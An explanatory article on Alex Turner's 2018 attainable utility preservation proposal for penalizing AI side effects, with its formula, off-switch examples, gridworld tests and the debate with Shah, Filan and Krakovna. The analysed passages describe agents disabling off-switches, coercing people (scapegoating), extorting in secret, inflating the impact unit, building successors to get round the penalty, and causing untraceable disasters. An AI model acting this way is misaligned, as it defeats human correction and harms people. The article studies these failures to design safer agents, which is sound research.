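# Alex Turner's "Towards a New Impact Measure" and the first debate over attainable utility preservation

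## What problem was Turner trying to solve, and what did Turner require of a solution?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for limiting the unintended damage an artificial agent does while it carries out a task. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed it in his September 2018 post "Towards a New Impact Measure". Under AUP, an agent loses reward whenever an action increases or decreases its ability to achieve a range of goals other than its own. The post set off a long technical argument, in which the researchers Rohin Shah, Daniel Filan and Stuart Armstrong raised the main objections. Turner had already worked through two attempts at the problem that year and had listed what any solution would have to achieve. Several of the later disputes stem from items on that list.

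### The vase in the way

Suppose a designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. A robot that maximizes its reward will break the vase, because going around it takes longer. Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem this way in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and vases have been the stock example since.

The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also scratch furniture or pull out cables, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) grant that case-by-case penalties may be enough for agents in a narrow set of environments. They doubt that the approach would scale, because it takes so much human input.

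Breaking the vase is a side effect, which Victoria Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. The word "unnecessary" excludes changes that the task requires. A robot told to make an omelette has to break eggs, so a rule against all irreversible changes would forbid making the omelette as well as breaking the vase.

An impact measure is an attempt to handle all such cases at once. It assigns a number to how much an action changes things, and the designer subtracts that number, times a scaling factor, from the agent's reward. Going around the vase takes the robot only a second or two longer, so even a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile. The reward for making an omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

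The larger hope was that an impact measure would limit the damage done by agents with the wrong goals. Turner's example was an agent that must keep a cauldron full of water. Filling the cauldron works, but filling it and then submerging the whole room works slightly better, since less can go wrong with the water level. Extreme pursuit of a badly written goal often means rearranging much of the world, so if rearrangement is penalized, the agent has reason to look for a plan that changes less. In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called this a minimal form of value alignment, in which the agent may not do what people want but at least avoids turning the planet into paperclips. Turner wanted a measure that would hold for arbitrarily powerful agents, which is a much stronger requirement than keeping an agent from breaking vases.

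### Two earlier measures

*Worrying about the Vase* presents Turner's first attempt, whitelisting, as a way to allow a few kinds of change and penalize all the rest. The agent divides what it perceives into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one might be, such as a vase or a bowl. Its designers show it examples of acceptable changes. If an action shifts the probabilities in a way the examples do not cover, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the shift. In 100 small random gridworlds (toy environments of squares on a board), an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects. The whitelisting agent broke almost none, though it failed up to ten of the levels when Turner made its perception noisy.

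The scheme depended heavily on how the agent divided the world into objects. An agent that came to see a floor as a collection of tiles might no longer count tearing it up as a forbidden change. Erasing a hard drive with a magnet would incur no penalty, because the agent would still classify it as a hard drive.

Relative reachability, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, does without a list. It compares the agent's present situation with a baseline, an imagined course of events in which the agent did something else or nothing at all, and penalizes the agent for states of the world that have become harder to reach. Write C(x; s) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty in the current state S, given a baseline state S′, is then

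d(S; S′) = Σₛ max(C(S′; s) − C(S; s), 0).

In the simplest case, C is 1 if the agent can reach s at all and 0 if it cannot, so the sum counts the states that the agent has made unreachable. This count grows as the agent does more damage. If a room has two vases, breaking the first makes two states unreachable (both vases whole, and only the second broken), and breaking the second adds a third (only the first broken). A cruder penalty for making the starting state unreachable would reach its maximum when the first vase broke, so it would give the agent no reason to spare the second.

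The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person eating sushi. If the baseline is the world when the agent was switched on, the eaten sushi counts as damage, and the agent has an incentive to take the food away. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the sushi is eaten in either case and the agent isn't penalized. Relative reachability with this inaction baseline was the only penalty that produced the desired behavior in all of their gridworld tests. Turner thought relative reachability was a step in the right direction but doubted it could work literally, since entropy may make it impossible to return the universe to an exact earlier configuration. Krakovna and colleagues had left a more tractable version for future work.

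### Clinginess and scapegoating

Whitelisting had another defect, which Turner called clinginess. An agent penalized for broken vases, no matter who breaks them, may stop other people from breaking them. Its safest course may be to put every vase, or every person, in protective storage.

In "Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures", another 2018 post, Turner showed why the obvious fix, penalizing the agent only for effects that would not have happened if it had done nothing, falls short when other people react to the agent. Suppose the agent pushes a vase to the left, and a person who can now reach it decides to smash it. The vase would be whole if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for the person's decision. This gives it an incentive to prevent such decisions.

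Turner then tried to divide up responsibility turn by turn. On each turn, the agent works out which effects would occur only if it acted, and it is penalized for those that also appear in the actual outcome. An agent that pushes a vase off a table and reliably catches it is therefore not penalized for breaking it. On Turner's analysis, the agent is also not penalized for other people's choices, so it has no need to control them. But it can avoid a penalty through what Turner called scapegoating, which means threatening or coercing a person into breaking the vase so that the damage is attributed to that person.

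Even though the analysis assumed an agent that could predict everyone perfectly, there was no neutral way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for their own reasons after the agent does something innocuous. Turner became more pessimistic about the problem and suspected that any solution would require judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable, but acknowledged that a better formulation might have gone unnoticed.

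### The sixteen requirements

"Impact Measure Desiderata" (2018) was Turner's attempt to describe a good impact measure before proposing another one. It lists sixteen desiderata, though the grouping below is not Turner's.

| Group | Requirement | What the measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Goal-agnostic | Work with any original goal, trading impact off smoothly against success |
| | Value-agnostic | Need no information about what humans value |
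| | Representation-agnostic | Give roughly the same result however the agent describes the world to itself |
| | Environment-agnostic | Work in any computable environment |
| Intelligibility | Natural kind | Rest on a universal, crisply defined concept |
| | Apparently rational | Avoid hacks, such as a hard-coded belief the agent can never revise |
| Proportion | Scope-sensitive | Penalize larger impacts more |
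| | Irreversibility-sensitive | Penalize impacts more the harder they are to undo |
| Safety under correction | Corrigible | Never make the agent less open to human correction |
| | Shutdown-safe | Penalize plans that would have a high impact if someone stopped the agent midway |
| Resistance to tricks | No offsetting | Give no incentive to cancel out effects artificially |
| | Clinginess and scapegoating avoidance | Escape the dilemma described above |
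| | Dynamic consistency | Give no incentive to circumvent the measure, including by building high-impact successors |
| | Robust | Penalize every objectively impactful action, without relying on a complete list of failure modes |
| Practicality | Knowably low impact | Let designers bound the impact before they switch the agent on |
| | Plausibly efficient | Be computable, or have a sensible approximation that is |

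Turner gave two reasons for keeping human values out of an impact measure. First, people want an impact measure in case the attempt to teach an AI human values goes wrong, and a measure built on learned values would probably fail in the same cases. Second, a measure that reliably told good changes from bad ones would already contain a solution to the whole alignment problem, because an agent instructed to maximize the good changes would be aligned. Counting how many of the initially accessible states remain accessible meets this requirement, but using a neural network that outputs how much "bad change" has occurred does not.

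The first reason is hard to dispute as engineering, since a backup should not fail for the same reason as the thing it backs up. But by 2021 Krakovna agreed with Shah that a measure probably could not satisfy the requirement and still be useful, and told AXRP so. Krakovna mentioned Armstrong's example of an agent that may knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but somebody might if it is a special kind, and only information about human preferences separates the two cases. Krakovna still saw a possible advantage in a separate impact penalty, even one learned from preferences, because people could inspect it more easily than a single learned reward covering everything.

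Turner required the measure to be a "natural kind", meaning that it should make sense at once ("there should be a click"). This requirement and independence from the environment both rested on the idea that humans and aliens would agree on some notion of impact if they looked for it. The natural-kind requirement is the least testable on the list, and Turner conceded in the comments that it was subjective.

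Shutdown safety concerns plans that are harmless only if completed. Turner compared such a plan to juggling bombs, which does no harm if the juggler is good but which nobody would call low-impact. People may want to switch an agent off at any moment, and that is dangerous if interrupting its plan would cause a disaster. Even if nobody switches the agent off, a single failed step has the same result.

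The ban on offsetting comes from an example by Krakovna and colleagues. A vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so a measure that penalizes any distance from that baseline penalizes the agent for keeping the vase intact. The agent collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt to break so that it avoids the penalty.

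The original paper used this example to criticize symmetric measures, which penalize preventing an irreversible event as much as causing it. Relative reachability in its simplest form avoids this problem, because an agent with an intact vase can still reach every state with a broken one. Krakovna explained on the podcast that the problem returns in a milder form once the measure also counts how long states take to reach, because broken-vase states are then a few steps further away and the agent receives a small penalty for each of those steps.

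Turner distinguished offsetting after the fact, as in the belt example, from offsetting in advance, where the agent first builds a device to do the offsetting for it. Turner wanted to rule out the first and was unsure about the second. Banning all advance arrangements might prevent an agent from building a self-driving car to take someone to work, if the measure judged each movement of the car apart from the rest of the plan. Allowing all of them would bring back the original problem with what Turner called "extra paperwork".

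One commenter rejected the requirement as written and gave two counterexamples. The commenter argued that an agent that has turned the world into diamond mines, and then notices that no humans are left, should bring them back. Similarly, if a system that cools a data center finds that its plan would double the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and it can easily build machines to return the level to normal, it should. Turner replied that the first agent should never have dug up the world, but found the data center example more reasonable, provided that nothing went wrong with the machines. Krakovna later moved toward the commenter's side, arguing that an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, which is a form of offsetting. A blanket ban looks too strong on this evidence, and the list contains no rule for distinguishing cases like the door from cases like the conveyor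 belt.

### The objection to "effects", and the retraction

Krakovna and colleagues had four requirements. A measure should penalize effects if and only if they are unnecessary for the objective, penalize the agent for its own effects but not for events in the environment, penalize irreversible effects more than reversible ones, and increase the penalty as irreversible effects accumulate. Turner included the last three in the longer list but dropped the first. Turner argued that the word "necessary" leaves most of the difficulty unresolved when the objective is a reward that an agent can always pursue a little harder.

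Turner's deeper complaint was about the word "effects". Counting effects requires first dividing the world into things that can be affected, and Turner saw no way to do this that would hold across environments and descriptions without drawing on human values. Whitelisting had run into this problem with its floors and tiles. The criticism is weaker against relative reachability, which counts reachable states rather than effects and handles "necessary" by weighing penalty against reward, much as Turner's first requirement does.

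Commenting on Matthew Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), Turner wrote that the list should no longer be the field's "guiding star". In a note added to the original post on July 31, 2020, Turner withdrew support for grading measures this way. The comment proposed starting from how people actually get an AI to do what they want. They specify a goal, watch what the agent does, and correct the goal when the result is wrong. The agent can permanently ruin this process by making what people want infeasible or much harder to achieve, or by gaining so much power that they can no longer correct it. Turner proposed judging a design by whether it rules out both.

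The 2020 note refers readers to Turner's sequence *Reframing Impact*, where Turner first asks why people regard some events as a big deal. Turner answers that impact happens to agents, through changes in their ability to get what they want. Scrambling stars that nobody will reach alters an enormous amount of matter but has no impact in this sense. The sequence replaces the sixteen requirements with three properties, for which Turner credits Shah: the measure should be easy to specify, give catastrophic plans a high score, and give reasonable plans a low one. The 2018 list did not include the last of these.

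## How does attainable utility preservation measure impact, and what did the 2018 post show?

"Towards a New Impact Measure", which Turner posted on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout, already centered on the idea that impact happens to agents. People might define a bad impact as a decrease in their ability to achieve their goals. Turner dropped the word "bad" and defined impact as any change in that ability.

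An action can lower that ability by using up time, energy or materials, or raise it for almost any goal by gaining money, computing power or control. AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of very different goals to favor the same means. AUP penalizes both increases and decreases in this ability, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses.

On this definition, making one paperclip has a low impact because the agent can still do many other things with its remaining energy. Turning the planet into paperclips has a high impact because undoing it would take a long time and the energy used could never be recovered. Turner drew a similar contrast for gains in ability. Tuning an algorithm for the task at hand barely affects most other goals, but inventing a powerful general-purpose optimizer improves the agent's prospects for nearly all of them.

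The formula measures the agent's own abilities. Turner considered measuring humanity's abilities instead, but found that complicated and expected that using the agent's as a stand-in would produce better behavior. This assumes that an agent whose options stay roughly the same will also leave people's options roughly the same. Turner offered this as an approximation and did not prove it.

### Building the formula

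At each step t, an AUP agent takes an action aₜ and then receives an observation oₜ. One of its actions is the null action ∅, doing nothing. A utility function u scores a sequence of actions and observations from 0 to 1. A switched-off agent receives no more observations, and Turner gives an empty record a score of 0 under every utility function.

The attainable utility of u is the score the agent could expect if it took a certain action now and then pursued u as well as possible for the next m steps. With h for the history so far,

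Qᵤ(h, aₜ) = E[oₜ] max[aₜ₊₁] E[oₜ₊₁] … max[aₜ₊ₘ] E[oₜ₊ₘ] u(aₜoₜ … aₜ₊ₘoₜ₊ₘ).

Here E[o] averages over the possible observations, using the probabilities in the agent's model of the world, and max[a] picks the action with the best expected result. The agent only calculates how well it could pursue u, without pursuing it.

Because u scores only the steps from t onward, attainable utility is mostly independent of past success. Turner compared it to the money a person could make within the next year, not counting what they already have. Shah objected that this makes some goals impossible to express, such as doing exactly five jumping jacks in the whole history of the universe. An agent that has already done five has achieved this goal for good, but the formula would still treat it as having done none. Turner suggested thinking of each auxiliary goal as belonging to an alien agent that takes over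 at the current moment and deserves no credit for someone else's jumping jacks. Shah mostly accepted this, though he still found it odd.

The penalty for an action adds up the changes in all the attainable utilities:

Penalty(h, a) = Σᵤ 2^(−ℓ(u)) × |Qᵤ(h, ∅) − Qᵤ(h, a)|.

The vertical bars discard the sign of the difference, so a gain in ability adds as much to the penalty as an equal loss. ℓ(u) is the length of u's description in bits. A goal with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and simpler goals count for more. The sum covers every computable utility function, meaning every scoring rule a computer program could carry out. No real agent could calculate this sum, and Turner presented it as the ideal that a practical version would approximate.

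AUP's comparison with doing nothing matters a great deal. One commenter imagined an agent that could seize control from humans who were about to put it in a box. The commenter expected AUP to penalize going into the box more heavily than seizing control, because the box would reduce the agent's abilities and seizing control would preserve them. Turner replied that the reverse is true, because if the agent will end up in the box by doing nothing, letting that happen carries no penalty and preventing it carries a heavy one.

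Turner calculated each penalty in two ways and used the larger result. The immediate penalty compares attainable utilities right after the action, which catches changes that fade, such as a temporary self-improvement. To catch effects that take time to develop, the long-term penalty compares attainable utilities at the end of the plan, after the agent has spent the remaining steps doing nothing.

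Suppose the plan is to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. To calculate the long-term penalty for walking, the agent compares two futures. In one it opens the door and waits for two steps, and in the other it opens the door, walks and waits for one step. Each action is therefore penalized only for the difference it makes. The penalties are absolute values, which cannot be negative, so a later action can never reduce the total, and the agent in the conveyor-belt example could not lower its total penalty by putting the vase back.

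### A budget measured in paperclips

A penalty of 0.03 means little by itself, so Turner scaled penalties against a small reference action. The designers build a device that makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, whenever the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending the signal is the impact unit. The designers also choose a whole number N as the budget, and the agent then ranks its plans by a modified utility,

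u′(plan) = u_A(plan) − Σₖ Penalty(aₖ) / (N × ImpactUnit),

where u_A is the utility function for the agent's task and the sum runs over the actions in the plan. Doing nothing has no penalty and scores at least 0, while the task utility never exceeds 1. If a plan's scaled penalties add up to more than 1, doing nothing is always better. The budget therefore limits the agent to N paperclips' worth of impact, as the agent itself measures it.

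An agent could get around this limit by making the impact unit larger, so Turner assigned a penalty of 1.01, just enough to rule an action out, to anything the agent expects to increase the unit. Turner also suggested measuring 50 similar actions and taking the smallest result above zero, in case making a paperclip had an unusually large impact. If the unit is zero, every action except doing nothing receives the 1.01 penalty. This would happen, for example, to an agent certain it would be off by the end of its operating period whatever it did.

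The formula so far counts only the actions an agent is still planning. If pressing a button keeps failing to produce the expected reward, the agent could press it forever, because each new plan ignores the penalties from earlier presses. Turner therefore added a running total of past penalties, which the agent subtracts from the value of any plan that involves acting. The total resets at the end of each epoch, a long period (100 years in Turner's example).

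Turner proposed starting with a small N and raising it until the agent became useful. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski warned that this invites people to be greedy. Turner agreed, but saw no way to find the right N automatically without bringing in human values.

Turner worked through the formula using the example of an agent in a room with a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. The agent's task is to get a square painted, and its four auxiliary goals are for the square to be painted, for it to be unpainted, to be in the closet and to be outside it. Each goal has a weight of 1/4, the budget is 1 and the impact unit is 0.5. Knocking over the paint makes one goal unattainable, for a penalty of 1/4, which scales to 1/2. The task is worth 1, so the agent gains 1/2 overall by painting the square. Entering the closet would make two goals unattainable and earn nothing, for a total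 of −1, so the agent stops after painting.

### Why the agent leaves its off-switch alone

In Turner's off-switch example, an agent stands in the left square of three, and a person nearby can turn it off unless it first disables the switch. Its task is to be in the left square. It has three auxiliary goals, which are to be in the left square, the center square and the right square, each with a weight of 1/3. The budget and impact unit are the same as before.

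Suppose the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that the person will switch it off. If it does nothing and the person does so, all three attainable utilities are 0. If it disables the switch, all three are 1. The penalty for disabling is therefore

0.95 × (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 0.95,

which scales to 0.95 / (1 × 0.5) = 1.9. Disabling the switch raises the agent's expected task utility only from 0.05 to 1, a gain of 0.95. The cost is twice the gain, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

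The agent also has a reason not to switch itself off. In the 5% of cases where the person would have left it running, switching itself off would destroy all three abilities and incur a scaled penalty of 0.1. Turner summed up the result as respect for "the expected status quo".

The outcome is the same if the agent wants to reach the right square and is certain that the person will turn it off first. Turner reused the figure of 1.9 here, though certainty would make it 2. In another variant, the agent at first thinks shutdown is only 0.1% likely and stays put, then sees the person preparing the switch. Doing nothing now leads to shutdown, so the baseline changes with the agent's expectations, and the penalty for disabling the switch is again about 1.9.

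These results depend on the budget. With N = 3 instead of 1, the scaled penalty in the first case would be about 0.63, less than the gain of 0.95, so the agent would disable the switch. Turner expected a much wider margin in practice, because an impact unit of 0.5 is half the largest possible penalty, while making a real paperclip should change an agent's abilities only slightly.

### What the theorems prove

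In Theorem 1, called "no free attainable utility", Turner proved that if an action changes how well an agent can achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal. Turner concluded that no plan can advance the agent's task without changing some other attainable utility.

The published proof was loose. Turner argued that a helpful action makes some high-scoring observation more likely, and so must also help with other goals that score this observation highly. One commenter pointed out that "high-scoring" had no definition, and that the same action might also make bad observations more likely. The commenter offered a simpler proof, using a goal that scores 1 if the agent takes this action now and 0 if it does nothing. This repairs the theorem but makes it look less significant, because such a goal exists for every action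 except the null action, whether or not the action is helpful. Shah thought that the theorem showed a bias toward inaction and did not show that AUP measures impact.

The theorem also assumes that the auxiliary goals include all computable utility functions, and Shah gave a case where it fails without this assumption. In his example, nobody can repair broken vases or flowerpots, and the agent's task is to stand in a particular place. There are infinitely many auxiliary goals, each of which values intact vases and intact flowerpots in a different proportion and gives a score of 0 if all of them are broken. If all the vases and flowerpots are already broken when the agent starts, every attainable utility stays at 0, so the agent can do anything without a penalty.

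Turner conceded the point, but suspected that the theorem's conclusion would hold in the real world for many finite sets of goals, so long as their attainable utilities were not always 0, because power helps with most goals. Shah's example matters in practice because any real agent would have to use a restricted set. Even with the full set, Theorem 1 guarantees only that some goal's attainability changes. That goal may have a long description and hence almost no weight, and Turner acknowledged that the theorem was not enough to show that AUP penalizes large impacts heavily.

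Theorem 3 generalizes the off-switch example. Suppose that avoiding shutdown is the best action for the agent's task, and that by staying on the agent expects to gain an additional modified utility of U. Turner's result is that the agent will accept shutdown whenever

U < Penalty(avoiding shutdown) / (N × ImpactUnit).

If the right-hand side is greater than 1, the agent accepts shutdown whatever its task. The theorem covers anything in the environment that might disable the agent, including things nobody designed as an off-switch. It requires an impact unit above zero and relies on the rule that a switched-off agent scores 0 on every goal. It does not establish that the penalty will be large enough in any actual environment. Turner believed that the right-hand side would almost always be far above 1 with a cautious budget, but he did not prove it.

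### Seven small worlds

Turner tested AUP against an ordinary reward-maximizing agent in seven gridworlds.

| World | What it tests | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Irreversibility | Reach the goal without pushing a block into a corner, where it would be stuck |
| Vase | Impact | Reach the goal without breaking the vase |
| Beware of Dog | Impact that depends on timing | Reach the goal without running over a moving dog |
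| Burning Building | Priorities | Leave an obstacle intact unless the building is on fire |
| Sushi | Clinginess | Reach the goal without stopping a person from eating the sushi |
| Conveyor Belt | Offsetting | Take the vase off the belt for a reward and not put it back; leave sushi on the belt alone |
| Survival Incentive | Corrigibility | Leave the off-switch alone, even though the agent will shut down after two turns |

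Each auxiliary goal scored 1 for a particular arrangement of the board and 0 for every other. One version of the AUP agent planned ahead using the simulator that ran the game, and it behaved as intended in all seven worlds. Another version had to learn the attainable utilities by trial and error, and it fell short in Beware of Dog and Survival Incentive. Its learning method could compare the results of waiting over only one step, but the harm to the dog and the shutdown can come later.

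In Beware of Dog, the planning agent waited until near the end of its plan to cross the dog's path. Turner took this as a sign that AUP avoids plans that would do harm if someone interrupted them. One commenter doubted this because the dog moves in a cycle and the agent could have crossed safely on an earlier pass. The commenter thought the agent might have had no preference about when to cross, and the experiment does not rule this out.

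Turner estimated that relative reachability would pass the first six tests and fail only Survival Incentive, but did not run the comparison. The estimate is plausible because the agent can achieve one of these auxiliary goals exactly when it can reach a certain state of the board, so the two measures are nearly the same here. They differ in Survival Incentive because disabling the off-switch increases the number of states the agent can reach, and relative reachability does not penalize increases. The other six worlds therefore provide little evidence for AUP over the earlier measure, and Turner said that only Survival Incentive let AUP "shine".

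Krakovna questioned how much even that world could show. The switch might be a supervisor's way of stopping the agent, which the agent should leave alone, or an ordinary obstacle, which it should remove. Nothing in the gridworld distinguishes the two cases, and an agent that avoids every increase in its abilities will wrongly leave an ordinary obstacle in place.

Someone had told Turner that the experiments were like demonstrating the intelligence of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, by having it play tic-tac-toe. Turner accepted that the worlds were simple but thought the experiments confirmed the basic premises. The experiments do show that the formula creates the intended incentives when a program can list and consider every state of the world. But an agent with a handful of moves on a small board has few opportunities to look for loopholes, so its success is weak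 evidence about a more capable agent.

### Power and random goals

Someone has to choose a short list of auxiliary goals for a practical AUP agent. For near-term agents, Turner suggested goals somewhat related to their surroundings. A factory robot might have goals related to cleaning and stacking pallets, and Turner conjectured that this would make it move around fairly carefully, even though nobody had told it which effects were bad.

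For advanced agents, Turner conjectured that AUP could use a random set of goals. Power helps with nearly any goal, so a large gain in power should noticeably change how attainable the goals are, whichever ones the designers pick. If so, a single goal might be enough. One candidate was the agent's own task, in which case the agent would try to succeed without changing its ability to succeed. Another was a goal that scores 1 whenever the agent is switched on. Turner also conjectured that AUP would heavily penalize general self-improvement, since becoming more capable helps with every goal.

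Later experiments supported part of this. In a follow-up, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner reported that AUP still produced low-impact behavior when the auxiliary goals were random. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. They penalized changes in the agent's ability to achieve one randomly generated goal. The agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. These results support the idea that the choice of goals matters little, but they concern ordinary side effects. The conjecture about advanced agents depends on what happens when an agent can seize a great deal of power, and none of these worlds allowed that.

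Turner was much more confident in the idea than in the mathematics. Turner checked off all sixteen requirements in the post, but explained that a check could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". Turner even checked off plausible efficiency without knowing how to make the method practical while keeping its other properties. Turner wrote that the formulas probably did not capture quite what was wanted, and explicitly did not claim that AUP was safe to use in an artificial general intelligence. One of the flaws Turner listed is that the long-term penalty captures less and less as the end of an epoch approaches, which may give an agent a reason to postpone its most consequential actions.

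## Would the penalty leave an agent able to do anything useful?

Shah's main criticism was that an agent under AUP might be unable to do anything useful. People want an impact measure to be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan, and still let the agent do useful work, but Shah doubted that any measure could do all three. Whether an outcome is a catastrophe depends on what people value, so a measure that contains no information about values cannot distinguish a disaster from a welcome change of the same size. It must therefore permit both or forbid both.

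### A penalty of 1.01

Turner's sixteen requirements did not mention usefulness, and Shah showed that a measure could meet all but one of them while stopping the agent from doing anything. His example assigns a penalty of 1.01 to every action except the null action. Under the scoring in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, any penalty above 1 rules an action out, so the agent never acts. This measure needs no information about human values, works in any environment and never makes the agent resist correction. It doesn't penalize larger or less reversible impacts more heavily, but Shah counted those requirements as met because the agent never causes such impacts. By his count, the measure failed only the requirement to be a "natural kind".

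Turner replied that this requirement was on the list too, but that he was thinking of adding one about usefulness. Shah answered that "anything other than inaction is impactful" seemed to him more natural than penalizing gains and losses alike. He argued that people can disagree about what is natural, but not about whether an agent that never acts is useless. Shah was right about the list, because a good set of requirements should easily exclude a measure that counts every action as impactful, but his example does not show that AUP itself is useless.

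Shah argued that AUP could keep an agent from doing almost anything that slightly raises its chance of being shut down. Suppose people are used to seeing the agent make paperclips, and any other action makes them slightly more likely to switch it off. If an action raises that chance by one percentage point, and the agent could otherwise fully achieve all its auxiliary goals, the penalty is about 0.01. If making a paperclip has a penalty of 0.0001 and the budget is ten paperclips, the scaled penalty is 0.01 / (10 × 0.0001) = 10. The agent could then do almost nothing except make paperclips. Turner had listed this as an open problem and did not know whether it made the method too restrictive.

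Turner's safeguards for the impact unit made the penalty more restrictive. One uses the smallest of 50 reference impacts as the unit, which enlarges every scaled penalty, and Turner agreed that this probably went too far. Another forbids any action that the agent expects to increase the unit. Shah guessed that about half of all actions would increase it at least slightly, which Turner called "a great point". Krakovna, commenting on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, worried that penalizing gains could "cripple" an agent by making it accept worse solutions than safety requires.

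These are defects of the 2018 formula, and Turner thought they could be fixed. Turner had worked on the method for two months, mostly on keeping dangerous plans out, and had spent perhaps five minutes on relaxing it. Turner also objected to concluding "it can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it", because researchers had been too pessimistic about impact measures before. Shah conceded that he had not proved his general claim or given an argument that should convince everyone, but he still wanted anyone who proposed a measure to explain why the claim did not apply to it.

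Filan also expected it to be hard to allow enough harmless plans without allowing harmful ones. When Turner asked what data he based this on, Filan replied that he had never tried to write a program that searches an unordered list in logarithmic time, yet was certain that nobody could. The comparison helps Turner more than Filan, because Filan's expectation about the penalty, unlike the limit on search, had not been proved.

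### Approval as a substitute for values

Turner thought AUP already made an agent somewhat sensitive to what people want, without anyone having to tell it what they like. An agent that expects people to switch it off if they dislike an action has a reason to avoid that action, because shutdown would remove all its abilities.

The agent calculates the long-term penalty by assuming that it will take an action and then wait, which gives people time to find out and react. One commenter asked whether an agent might extort someone and force the victim to keep it secret. Turner answered that the agent would have to be extremely sure the victim would keep the secret. A threat against the people who control the switch would not be credible, since they could see that the agent planned to do nothing afterwards.

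The formula penalizes lowering the chance of shutdown as much as raising it. Approval therefore works as Turner hoped only if people would probably leave an idle agent running, because then pleasing them can barely lower that chance, while upsetting them can raise it a lot. If they were about to switch the agent off, the formula would heavily penalize an action good enough to change their minds.

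Shah welcomed the idea but thought it covered too little. If an asteroid were about to wipe out humanity, an AUP agent could not stop it, even if it knew that everyone would want it to. It also could not build self-replicating space probes for people who needed its help. Turner believed there was a way to get the probes built, but had not yet published it.

Shah also argued that the more AUP relies on approval, the more it depends on human values. He quoted Turner's warning against basing an impact measure on value learning, meaning methods for teaching an AI what people want. Turner replied that approval requires no value-learning input. The designers don't have to supply any, but the agent still has to predict how people will react, and if it predicts badly, its penalties will be wrong.

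Filan pointed out that the agent would care only about the reactions it expected, not about what people would think if they knew everything, so it could cause a natural disaster if nobody would trace the disaster back to it. Turner's rough intuition was that even a fairly small chance of discovery would deter the agent. Filan answered that most machine learning systems were extremely hard to understand with the tools then available.

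### The elder-care robot and AlphaGo

Turner challenged the critics to name a goal that an AUP agent could not achieve with low impact. Shah proposed designing a robot to care for elderly people. He tentatively claimed that AUP would either prevent an agent from doing this or also permit a catastrophe under some other combination of goal and plan. One reason was that people might learn from the robot's design how to build a dangerous general AI, which makes an ordinary product hard to distinguish from a major change in what people can do.

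Shah said he would drop the claim if approval and intent verification (Turner's rule against steps that don't advance the task) turned out to have strong effects, but he would then call AUP a form of value learning. Turner did not try to refute the example. However, nobody worked out the penalties for designing such a robot, so the example illustrates Shah's worry but doesn't show that it is correct.

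Turner also asked for an example of a terrible outcome that a value-agnostic measure would score as low-impact. In the comments on Turner's list of requirements, Shah had given the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading human Go player in 2016. He imagined a world where people cared so much about human superiority at games that AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. Turner objected that the example depended on human values and that building AlphaGo had a minuscule objective impact. Shah replied that this was his point, because the measure would have let the catastrophe happen in such a world.

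Turner later gave a better answer: a low-impact agent can beat people at Go and still leave them able to win again, if only by switching it off. Turner argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, and that a single defeat does not ruin human goals forever. Another commenter suggested that "never cause an instance of extreme suffering" might be a goal that one failure ruins forever. Turner granted that AUP does nothing about suffering inside an agent's own computations, but considered that a separate problem.

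Shah accepted that the AlphaGo example was a bit extreme. The example works logically, because for any value-agnostic measure someone can imagine values that make a permitted action catastrophic. Turner replied by limiting the question to values people actually have, and Shah's claim remained unproved for those values.

### Safe plans with unsafe beginnings

Filan thought AUP advanced the state of the art, but he wanted an impact measure for a different purpose, to keep the world within the narrow range of conditions in which people thrive. He would compare the agent's effects with normality, whereas AUP compares each action with doing nothing from that point on.

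He gave the example of a nuclear reactor, which an agent could build before or after its safety features. The finished plants are identical, but AUP treats the two plans very differently because it judges each step as if the agent stopped there. Filan found this "whacky and dangerous". Turner replied that judging steps this way makes plans safer to interrupt and less dependent on accurate predictions. The reactor is a poor example for Filan's case, since most people would want the safety features first.

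His example of highway driving is stronger. A driver who suddenly does nothing will crash, however the steps are ordered, yet competent driving is not a high-impact activity. Turner called the point "totally valid", but suggested that the agent could build a self-driving car and start it with a single action. Filan noticed that an agent might then do everything this way, creating a successor to carry out its plan and doing nothing itself. The successor would be harder for people to interrupt, so the workaround loses some of the safety that Turner wanted from judging each step separately.

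Turner's broader defense was that it is enough for a measure to leave one acceptable way of doing each task. If designers raise the budget gradually, he argued, the first plan that works will be the one with the least impact. Filan replied that this reassures only people who already accept AUP's definition of impact. He was also not convinced that an acceptable alternative exists whenever AUP forbids a reasonable plan.

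The disagreement over natural disasters was sharper. If a disaster will wipe out humanity unless the agent intervenes, the disaster is part of the baseline and preventing it counts as a large impact. Filan added that an agent might not even warn people if the warning would save them. He thought AUP would allow the warning only if it would also allow the agent to cause the disaster. Turner denied this, arguing that people would disapprove of the agent causing a disaster and that an agent whose task was to prevent disasters would gain nothing by causing one.

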